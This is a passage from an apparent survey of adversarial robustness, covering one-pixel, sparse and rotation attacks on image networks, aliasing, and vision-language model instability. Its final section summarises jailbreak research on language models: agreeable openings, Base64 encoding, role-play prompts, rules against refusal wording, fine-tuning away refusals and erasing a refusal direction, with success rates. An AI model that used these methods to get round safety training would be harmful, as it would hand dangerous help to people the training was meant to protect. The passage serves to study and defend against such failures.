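The pixel's position clearly matters, so a small lead cannot be the whole explanation. If almost any disturbance could push these pictures across a boundary, the random pixels should have worked much more often. Random search can still do fairly well, because even a 3% chance of success per try adds up over many tries.

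Vargas and Su concluded that the vulnerable parts of a network are its receptive fields. In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below, called its receptive field, and neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units. This would explain why an adjacent pixel worked about ten times as often as a random one in ResNet. But an adjacent pixel still failed about two-thirds of the time, so Vargas and Su overstated the result by calling neighbouring pixels "equally vulnerable". The result also fits a simpler explanation, that both pixels lie on a part of the object that matters for its label.

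Vargas and Su also traced how the change spreads through ResNet. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids of numbers, called feature maps. They subtracted the feature maps for the altered picture from those for the original, then took either the largest or the average difference at each position. They call the result a propagation map. In one successful attack, the change began at a single point and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

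Some spreading is unavoidable. If each unit reads a 3-by-3 patch, one pixel can influence a 3-by-3 area after one layer, 5-by-5 after two and 21-by-21 after ten. Failed attacks often spread as strongly as successful ones. One failed attack lowered ResNet's confidence in the correct label from 99% to 52%, but another with similarly strong effects lowered it only from 100% to 99%. Across 318 successes and 682 failures, the average difference in each layer did not distinguish the two groups, although the successful pixels tended to be nearer the centre of the picture. Propagation maps show that a one-pixel change can reach the whole network, but not why it changes only some labels.

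### Sparse attacks as a separate problem

Earlier attacks, including the local search of 2016, had also limited how many pixels could change. Su and colleagues discuss a gradient-based one that altered about 4% of the pixels in its example, often visibly. They reduced the limit to a single pixel and showed that an attacker who sees only probabilities can still sometimes succeed. Allowing three pixels instead of one raised the attack's success against AllConv on the Kaggle set from 68.71% to 86.53%.

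A defence against small changes to every pixel does not necessarily protect a network from large changes to a few. The L0 limit is also harder to work with mathematically. Under an L1, L2 or L-infinity limit, the set of permitted perturbations is convex, so any mixture of two permitted perturbations is also permitted. Under an L0 limit of one pixel, an attacker may change the top-left pixel or the bottom-right one, but a half-and-half mixture changes both and breaks the limit. The attacker therefore has to choose which pixels to change as well as how much to change them, and cannot simply shift gradually from one choice of pixels to another.

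Croce and Hein's *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced two attacks for this setting, CornerSearch and PGD₀. PGD₀ adapts PGD by keeping only a fixed number of changed pixels after each step and restoring the others. Both attacks were more effective than the others tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein also used PGD₀ for adversarial training. On MNIST, networks trained against L0 or L2 changes resisted sparse attacks best.

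Later work has not settled how well such training protects a network. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports that adversarial training alone failed against sparse attacks, including Sparse-RS, a random search that was then the strongest available. The paper's own defence did better on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in a setting that also limits how far each value can change. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduces a stronger gradient-based attack, sPGD, and uses it for training. It compares sPGD with PGD₀ and SparseFool, which are also white-box attacks, meaning they need access to the model. The comparison leaves out most earlier white-box sparse attacks because they were of so little use in adversarial training.

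*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that adversarial training that uses less computation leads to catastrophic overfitting under L0 limits too, and that the loss is much more uneven there than under the other three norms. It proposes smoothing the loss, partly by training on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes instead of giving it all to one. This method produced the best results at the time among efficient defences against sparse attacks.

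A single altered pixel is also easier to remove or detect than a faint pattern across the whole picture. Smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a value based on its neighbours, can remove an isolated pixel. One type of detector compares the network's labels before and after smoothing and flags the image if they differ. Su and colleagues did not expect their attack to evade such detectors any better than other L0 attacks, though they noted that the extra processing takes time and may affect accuracy.

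Hardly anyone has tested the one-pixel attack on current image models. Morshed and colleagues searched for studies published up to February 2026 and selected 32. Most relied on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, and only four used a wide range of data. Almost none gave standardised results for vision transformers or for the image encoders of models that handle both images and text, such as CLIP. Morshed and colleagues caution that this gap is not evidence that newer models are more or less vulnerable.

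## Rotation and translation attacks

FGSM, PGD and the one-pixel attack all change pixel values and limit the change by a norm. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, final version 2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues instead rotated images slightly and translated (shifted) them. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing, in 2015, that small rotations and translations can fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fawzi and Frossard measured the smallest transformation that fooled each network and used it to compare designs and training methods. Engstrom and colleagues compared ways of searching for a harmful transformation and tested several defences.

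### Three numbers per picture

Each attack consists of an angle θ, a sideways shift δu and a vertical shift δv. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the picture, moves to

u′ = u · cos θ − v · sin θ + δu

v′ = u · sin θ + v · cos θ + δv

For example, a 30-degree rotation moves a pixel from (10, 0) to about (8.7, 5), and a sideways shift of 3 then moves it to (11.7, 5). The new positions rarely line up with the pixel grid, so the program blends neighbouring pixels to produce the new image. Any area left empty becomes black.

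Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the picture's size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on their 299-pixel-wide ImageNet pictures. A person can easily see the change but will usually still recognise what is in the picture.

They searched for harmful settings in three ways:

- The gradient search starts from a random setting and takes 200 steps of projected gradient descent, adjusting the three numbers instead of the pixels.
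- The grid search tries 5 sideways shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 775 settings.
- The worst-of-10 search tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

Only the gradient search needs access to the network's internals. These are the accuracies of ordinary networks:

| Pictures | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
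| Unaltered | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

A single random rotation and translation lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Worst-of-10 made ten queries per picture, compared with thousands for the one-pixel attack.

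Rotation did more damage than translation. On CIFAR-10, a grid of rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7%, and a grid of shifts alone reduced it to 66.2%. On MNIST, accuracy was 71.0% with rotations alone and 89.8% with shifts alone, but combining the two did much more damage.

Even the grid results are only upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, because there may be harmful settings between the ones tested. The CIFAR-10 grid tested shifts 1.5 pixels apart and angles 2 degrees apart.

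### Why ten guesses beat two hundred gradient steps

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the gradient search did about as well as trying one random rotation and translation. The search also started from a random setting, so its 200 steps added almost nothing.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for a few pictures against rotation angle and sideways shift. The surface had many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops, even if the loss is still too low to change the label. On MNIST, the surface had fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that caused errors did not form one continuous range, so a network could misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one, and then misclassify it again.

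Mądry and colleagues had found the opposite for small pixel changes, where gradient searches from many starting points reached similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the uneven loss surface becomes a serious obstacle when there are only three numbers to adjust. With thousands of pixels, a search that can't raise the loss any further in one direction can often raise it in another, but with three numbers it may get stuck. Three numbers are few enough for a grid search, though, which would be impossible over thousands of pixels.

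Random guessing works because it does not depend on the shape of the surface. If a share p of all settings fools the network on some picture, the chance that at least one of k random tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 20% of settings work, ten tries all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the attack succeeds about 89% of the time. If only 5% work, it succeeds about 40% of the time, and if 1% work, about 10% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to repeatedly varying a prompt at random.

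The formula applies to a single picture and gives the wrong answer if p is an average over many pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 60.9% under one random setting. If every picture had the same 39.1% chance of failing, accuracy after ten tries would be below 1%, but it was 20.1%. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives about 1%, but measured accuracy was 47.8%. Failures must therefore be concentrated in certain pictures, while others withstand nearly every setting. Engstrom and colleagues confirmed this by counting the grid settings that caused an error for each picture. Most pictures had only a few, but a significant fraction failed on at least a fifth of the grid.

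### Cropping and the black border

Turning or sliding a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, so the networks might have failed because part of the object was missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the padded pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping is not the main explanation.

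Cutting off the edges of the image explains part of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10. Under a grid of shifts alone, accuracy was 83.4% with the black canvas and 66.2% when the shifts cut off the edges. On ImageNet, however, accuracy under shifts was much lower with the canvas (28.0%) than without it (60.4%).

The attack also works without the black border. When Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty areas of CIFAR-10 pictures with a mirror image of the edge, grid search reduced accuracy to 5.4%. They report 8.1% accuracy with black filling in that comparison but 2.8% in their main results, for what appears to be the same test. This discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

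### The limits of pixel distance

In a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, every row reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If the stripes move sideways by one pixel, the row becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Every pixel has changed by the largest possible amount, so all four norms are at their maximum, but a person would call the two pictures the same. The same thing happens to a lesser extent along every sharp edge in a photograph.

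Researchers had mostly treated two pictures as similar if the distance between them was small enough. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such pictures look alike, but pointed out that pictures can look alike without being close in any norm. This would matter less if training against small pixel changes also protected networks from rotations and shifts. It did not, as these accuracies under grid search show:

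| Training | MNIST, rotations and shifts | MNIST, shifts only | CIFAR-10, rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.0% | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Against L-infinity attacks | 1.2% | 34.1% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, the training made the network far more vulnerable to shifts. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack by about three points but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely separate.

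A high score under an L-infinity attack is therefore evidence of robustness to small pixel changes and little else. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack had already used a different limit from the usual one, but it still measured similarity by a norm. Rotation and translation attacks made it hard to defend norms as a general definition of similarity. Engstrom and colleagues proposed combining pixel distance with rotations and shifts as a next step towards the right definition. This would cover more of the changes that people ignore, but not others, such as a change of viewpoint.

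### Partial defences

The obvious remedy is data augmentation, which here means rotating and shifting the training pictures at random. Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks on the worst of ten random settings for each picture, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Their last defence was voting, in which the network labels several slightly rotated and shifted copies of a picture and outputs the most common label. These are the accuracies under grid search:

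| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random augmentation | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 97.0% | 77.3% | 56.5% |

Random augmentation nearly solved the problem on MNIST, but on ImageNet it gained only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 76.0% to 66.0%. Worst-of-10 training gained 21 points on ImageNet without lowering accuracy on unaltered pictures. Training on a slightly wider range of rotations and shifts raised the CIFAR-10 result with voting to 81.5%.

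The benefit of augmentation can also be quite specific to the training pictures. A CIFAR-10 network trained with black borders scored 59.9% under grid search when the borders were black but only 40.6% when they were mirrored, so it had evidently not learned to ignore rotations and shifts in general.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

Errors on shifted images were more puzzling than errors on rotated ones, because engineers had designed convolutional networks partly to ignore shifts. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so moving the input moves the output. If the network then averages each feature map over all positions, the result should not depend on where the object was.

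*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) found that this reasoning leaves out subsampling. To save computation, most networks keep only some of the values in a feature map. With a stride of two, they keep every second value. Suppose a filter outputs 1 exactly where it finds part of an object, such as an ear, and 0 everywhere else. The table shows how one row of its output changes when the object moves one pixel to the left. Subsampling keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh values.

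| Step | Original position | One pixel to the left | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Subsampled with a stride of two | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the original position, subsampling discards the only sign of the ear. After the shift, subsampling keeps it, so the later layers receive different information from a nearly identical picture. Moving the object by two pixels would restore the original pattern. Deep networks subsample repeatedly, so the strides multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks they tested, at 60, so the network should be exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts.

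This is a case of aliasing, a familiar problem in signal processing. Recording a pattern faithfully requires sampling it at least twice as often as its finest detail repeats. With sparser samples, the same pattern can look different depending on where sampling starts.

Azulay and Weiss tested several well-known networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed the predicted label in up to about 30% of cases. When they used crops similar to the training pictures, the label changed in between 5% and 14% of cases, so the larger figure partly reflects the unusual presentation. They used the same shift for every picture instead of searching for a harmful one, and the shift was too small for a person to notice. This makes the result better evidence of everyday unreliability than a search over rotations of up to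 30 degrees.

Two further experiments by Azulay and Weiss support the explanation. When they classified pictures from the early layers of a network, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The rate rose in deeper layers, which come after more subsampling. They also trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. Shifts never changed its output, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary version, at around 80%. However, removing subsampling takes too much computation to be practical for large pictures.

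Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, found the pattern this explanation predicts. They shifted MNIST digits and tested small networks whose pooling layers summarise values in blocks of two, three or four pixels. Accuracy was highest when the shift was a multiple of the block size and dropped in between.

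### What training can and cannot teach

Azulay and Weiss argued that a network trained on randomly cropped pictures learns to ignore shifts only in pictures like those it has seen. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier is a close-up of the dog's face in the middle of the frame. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label when a test picture closely resembled the training pictures, but they did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical pictures, even though these were ordinary crops with no black border. The same limit on what the network learns may also explain why random augmentation transferred so poorly between black and mirrored borders.

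Earlier work seems to contradict the emphasis on subsampling. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) shifted MNIST digits by up to ten pixels and found that augmentation affected translation invariance much more than the number of pooling layers did. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive to shifts than a deeper network with pooling trained only on centred digits.

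The two results are compatible because all of Kauderer-Abrams's networks ended in a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for each position. Such a layer can respond differently to the same digit in different places even if no earlier layer subsamples, so it has to learn from examples that position doesn't matter. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues consider these layers the main cause of sensitivity to position. When they modified VGG-16 to average over all positions, the average accuracy lost to shifts on part of ImageNet fell from 0.09 to 0.05. Some sensitivity remained, in a repeating pattern that they traced to pooling.

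Aliasing may also contribute to errors on rotated images, because Azulay and Weiss's argument extends to smooth distortions that move each part of an object by a slightly different amount. But a filter that responds to upright edges may not respond to tilted ones, even without subsampling. Averaging over positions is not designed to help with this, and the networks that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested all lost accuracy steadily as the angle increased to 20 degrees. Most of the CIFAR-10 damage in 2017 came from rotation, so aliasing cannot fully explain it. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained too few rotated pictures, and random augmentation did raise accuracy under a grid of rotations from 24.7% to 76.3%.

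### Blurring before subsampling

The standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, and Zhang adapted this to neural networks in 2019. A typical pooling layer takes the largest value in each small block, moving two pixels at a time. Zhang's version moves one pixel at a time, then blurs and subsamples the result.

Blurring the same row of numbers shows why this helps and why it is not enough. The blur spreads each value over three neighbouring positions with weights 1, 2 and 1.

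| Step | Original position | One pixel to the left | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0 0 1 2 1 0 0 | 0 1 2 1 0 0 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Subsampled with a stride of two | 0 1 1 0 | 0 2 0 0 | 2 and 2 |
| After subtracting 1 and replacing negative values with 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 and 1 |

After blurring and subsampling, the totals agree. The last row applies an ordinary ReLU unit, and the totals differ again. (The example simplifies one by Azulay and Weiss, who used a wider blur.) Blurring cannot guarantee invariance, because whether a network avoids the problem depends on its weights.

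Zhang's method made CIFAR-10 networks considerably more stable but helped much less on ImageNet. When Azulay and Weiss tested the improved ImageNet networks on small pictures against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time.

### Vision transformers and very large training sets

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) points out that this step is equivalent to a convolution whose stride is the width of a patch. A shift of one pixel therefore changes the contents of every patch. Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer to avoid aliasing throughout and let an attacker choose the worst shift of up to six pixels in each direction. Pixels that left one side of the picture reappeared on the other.

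| Model | Unaltered ImageNet pictures | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| Alias-free version | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| Larger transformer | 82.0% | 70.9% |
| Alias-free version | 81.8% | 81.3% |

The redesign nearly eliminated the weakness without reducing ordinary accuracy, which is strong evidence that aliasing caused the weakness. The larger alias-free model took 487 hours to train, about seven times as long as the original. It was also less stable under more realistic shifts, in which new content enters the frame, though it did better than the other models tested.

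Researchers also hoped that very large training sets would teach models to ignore shifts. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation* on two large image models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They moved the frame by one pixel within a slightly larger picture, as if the camera had turned very slightly, and recorded whether the worst such shift changed the predicted label. They also used each model's internal description of the picture to find the most similar one among 1,300 others of the same class, and recorded whether the shift changed which picture was most similar.

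| Model | Most similar picture changes | Label changes, worst shift | Label changes, random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (older network) | 53.7% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 43.0% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2 | 37.6% | 6.6% | 2.4% |

Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly affects about 40% of pictures, comes from the first column. This test is demanding because many of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar, so a slight change can reorder them. The label is a better guide to whether a classifier would fail. Judged by label, DINOv2 was about twice as stable as ResNet-50, while OpenCLIP was no more stable than ResNet-50.

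They also found a remedy that needs no retraining. A simple fixed formula scores every possible crop of the picture, and only the highest-scoring crop goes to the model. When the picture moves, that crop usually moves with it, so the model receives exactly the same pixels as before. The whole system becomes more stable, although the model itself is no less sensitive to shifts. The formula does not have to find the object; a random one also worked. With DINOv2, the share of labels that the worst one-pixel shift could change fell to 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

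The patch grid still has a small but measurable effect on average performance in newer models. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) tested DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on tasks that need an answer for every pixel, such as outlining roads and cars. Ercan ran the model with the patch grid in four positions and averaged the results. On street scenes, this raised the score for overlap with the correct outlines from 52.9 to 53.5, while ordinary averaging over four shifted pictures raised it to 53.2.

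### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and replies in words. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that a picture contained two monarch butterflies, then changed its answer to "no" when the picture was shifted two pixels to the left.

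Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 pictures. At least one of eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed the answer on 19% of pictures for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees in either direction changed the answer on 15% and 16%, respectively. Some of the rotation changes were legitimate, because a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up depends on which way the picture is turned. But they found that rotation also changed many answers that should not depend on it.

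A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer about 8% of the time. If every picture were equally vulnerable, eight independent tries would change the answer on about 49% of pictures, rather than the observed 19%. The failures were therefore concentrated in certain pictures, as with the older classifiers. At least for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answers that never changed were also more likely to be correct, so instability is partly a sign that the question is hard for the model.

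Both commercial models are now old, but *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates for a newer open model, Qwen3-VL-2B. Shifts changed at least one answer on 16.8% of pictures, and rotations did so on 16.6%. Larger models were more accurate but no less likely to change their answers. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 65.4% on unaltered pictures, compared with 61.7% for the 2B version. At least one alteration changed the 4B model's answer on 47.6% of pictures, compared with 37.6% for the 2B model. These two figures also include text written over the picture, the most disruptive change.

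Recognising that a picture has been rotated is a separate ability, and it too depends on the kind of picture. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of pictures and asked whether one was a rotated copy of the other. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the rotated copies when the pictures were photographs, but only 70% when they were handwritten characters. The two tests used different angles, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that models rely more on recognising the object than on comparing shapes.

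Shifting a picture can correct a model's answer as well as make it wrong. In one set of nearly 28,000 shifted pictures, Wani and colleagues counted 694 correct answers that became wrong and 618 wrong ones that became correct, so overall accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points. This may explain why *GeoBench* (2025), a benchmark of geometry problems, reports that random rotations within 20 degrees left the scores of Qwen models almost unchanged. Many individual answers can change while the average score stays stable, and an attacker who can try several versions of a picture needs only one that the model gets wrong.

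## What simple jailbreaks have revealed about safety training

An attacker who wants a language model to answer a harmful request also needs only one success. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used simple jailbreaks to investigate why refusal fails, and arrived at four explanations. They tested each one with a comparison or an intervention that could have produced evidence against it, rather than relying on a success rate alone.

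### How developers train a model to refuse

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This produces a base model, which will continue a harmful request much as it continues any other text.

Developers then train the model further on a much smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate replies that people have written, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes its own replies, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds that people prefer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Developers also look for harmful requests that still succeed and add them to the training data, and they sometimes put separate filters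 on inputs and outputs.

No training set can contain every wording of every harmful request, so the model has to generalise from a limited number of refusals. Researchers measure how often it fails to do so by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test requests on which an attack works. Another language model usually judges the replies.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

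In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons for the failures. One is competing objectives. A model learns to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can make these aims conflict, for instance by asking the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, and refusals rarely come after such an opening in ordinary text.

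The other is mismatched generalisation. A base model learns from far more varied text than safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse, such as Base64, a standard code for writing data as plain characters.

Both ideas make predictions. A neutral opening should work less well than an agreeable one, and Base64 should fail on a model that can't read it. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including controls, on 32 harmful requests drawn from developers' own safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows how often the models gave an answer on the forbidden topic:

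| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Combination of several tricks | 94% | 81% |

On GPT-4, one opening succeeded on seven of the 32 requests and the other on two. The result for refusal wording is better supported, at eight successes against none, and it also holds for Claude. On the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 succeeded on only 3% of requests, and 91% of the replies were unclear, mostly because the model could not follow the encoded text. This is the best evidence for mismatched generalisation, since a more capable model was more vulnerable, as predicted. Wei and colleagues also concluded that encoding the request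 matters more than encoding the reply, but the difference on GPT-4 was only three successes against two, and on Claude the order was reversed.

To check that they had not fitted their attacks to the 32 requests, they tried the best ones on 317 new requests that neither model would answer when asked directly. The combination succeeded on 93% of these requests with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

The role-play prompt came from a website where users shared jailbreaks and voted on them. It succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Claude refused even a harmless request in that form, but for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the other tricks worked on it. Similarly, networks trained only on FGSM pictures resisted that attack but few others. Wei and colleagues don't draw this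 parallel. When they compare jailbreaks with adversarial examples, they stress the differences. A jailbreak draws out an unsafe ability instead of causing an error, people can usually understand how it works, and the same one can work for many requests.

They had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their explanations only indirectly. The two categories are also broad enough that most jailbreaks can be made to fit them after the fact. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes them as a prominent hypothesis and says the exact reasons for failure are not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that combining tricks a model resists one at a time can still get past its training, and takes this as support for mismatched generalisation.

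### Safety training that stops after a few words

Getting a model to start its reply agreeably might work because safety training changes little beyond the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing the base and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama and Gemma models each began their replies with one of a few stock refusal phrases about 96% of the time. Qi and colleagues then made the base models, which had no safety training, start their replies with such phrases. This alone reduced harmful replies from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma.

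They also measured how far safety training had changed the models' predictions at each position in a harmful reply. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the safety-trained model's probability for each possible next token and q is the base model's, then

KL divergence = sum over tokens of p · log(p / q)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the safety-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the base model gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is 1.14. If both models give the same probabilities, it is zero. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

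This matters because the probability of a whole harmful reply is a product:

P(reply) = P(first token) · P(rest, given the first token)

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely just by making its opening unlikely, without making the model less likely to continue once it has begun. Nothing in ordinary training corrects this. People do not write examples in which a reply starts to help with a crime and then refuses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening for RLHF to penalise.

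Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the missing examples to training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse 256 harmful requests, and half the time the refusal began after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful reply. They also included ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying the first 5 tokens of a harmful reply | 42.1% | 2.8% |
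| Supplying the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varying the settings for random sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two rows show the largest improvements, but they are the weakest evidence because the attack closely resembles the new training data. The model also became better at resisting the other two attacks, which do not resemble that data. But the optimised string still worked on nearly a fifth of the requests, so depth is not the whole problem.

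A second experiment supports the explanation. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised the same model's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. The largest changes were in the first few tokens of the replies. When Qi and colleagues penalised changes, mainly those to the first five tokens, the rate after complete training on the same examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

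This resembles gradient masking, although the comparison is not part of Qi and colleagues' argument. One-step adversarial training hid harmful changes from FGSM without removing them. Similarly, safety training made the first words of a reply look safe but left the rest much as it was. The remedy for both was to train on the cases that ordinary training had missed.

Later models still have this weakness by default, but researchers have found more ways to reduce it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changes the order of the training examples. Averaged over three models, its measure of suppression between tokens 20 and 100 of unsafe replies rose from 3.3 under standard DPO to 9.0, and the models resisted supplied openings better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful reply continues. These signs are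 clear only when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn, and are faint at the words of the reply itself. So a model can have internal information about harm and still continue the reply.

### One direction for refusal

At every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible lists. Erasing that direction means removing the part of a list that lies along it. For example, erasing the direction (1, 0) from the list (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

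They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Erasing it stopped most refusals of harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. Together, the two tests are much stronger evidence than either alone, because erasing the direction could have stopped refusals by damaging the model. After the erasure, the largest model of each family scored within 1.5 points of its original score on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but 1.0 to 3.5 points lower on a test of truthfulness.

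One of their results suggests that refusal does not depend on this direction alone. With the direction erased, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests. When it also received its default system prompt, standing instructions that included safety guidelines, the figure was 4.4%. Including the default system prompt made almost no difference to Qwen 72B, which gave harmful answers to 78.0% of requests with the prompt and 79.2% without it.

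Arditi and colleagues connected the direction to jailbreaks in a small experiment with one optimised string and one model, Qwen 1.8B. Adding the string to harmful requests reduced activity along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while adding random strings of the same length did not. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) later reported a similar drop under jailbreak prompts and used it to design a defence.

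The finding can be compared with the linear explanation of image errors, although Arditi and colleagues do not make the comparison. In both cases, moving along a single direction changes the outcome. The refusal direction is also a difference between two averages, much like the perturbation that Tanay and Griffin described for 3s and 7s. But FGSM relies on many tiny changes to the input, whereas erasing the refusal direction alters the model's internal activity by as much as necessary and leaves the input unchanged. The finding therefore does not show that many small changes to a prompt add up in the same way. Like the linear explanation, it shows how to change the behaviour but not why training left it so easy to change.

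*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) offers a partial answer from OLMo-3, a model with public versions from many stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed while it was learning to predict text. The refusal direction hardly existed then, and its cosine similarity with the nearest equivalent in the base model was 0.155, where 1 would mean the same direction. Refusal seems to be a thin later addition that uses a signal for harm but little of the model's broader moral knowledge. Erasing the direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero and barely affected moral judgements, though the starting rate was low. Results also varied between models. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B drew on broader moral content, and GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning could change whether it refused.

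### More than one direction

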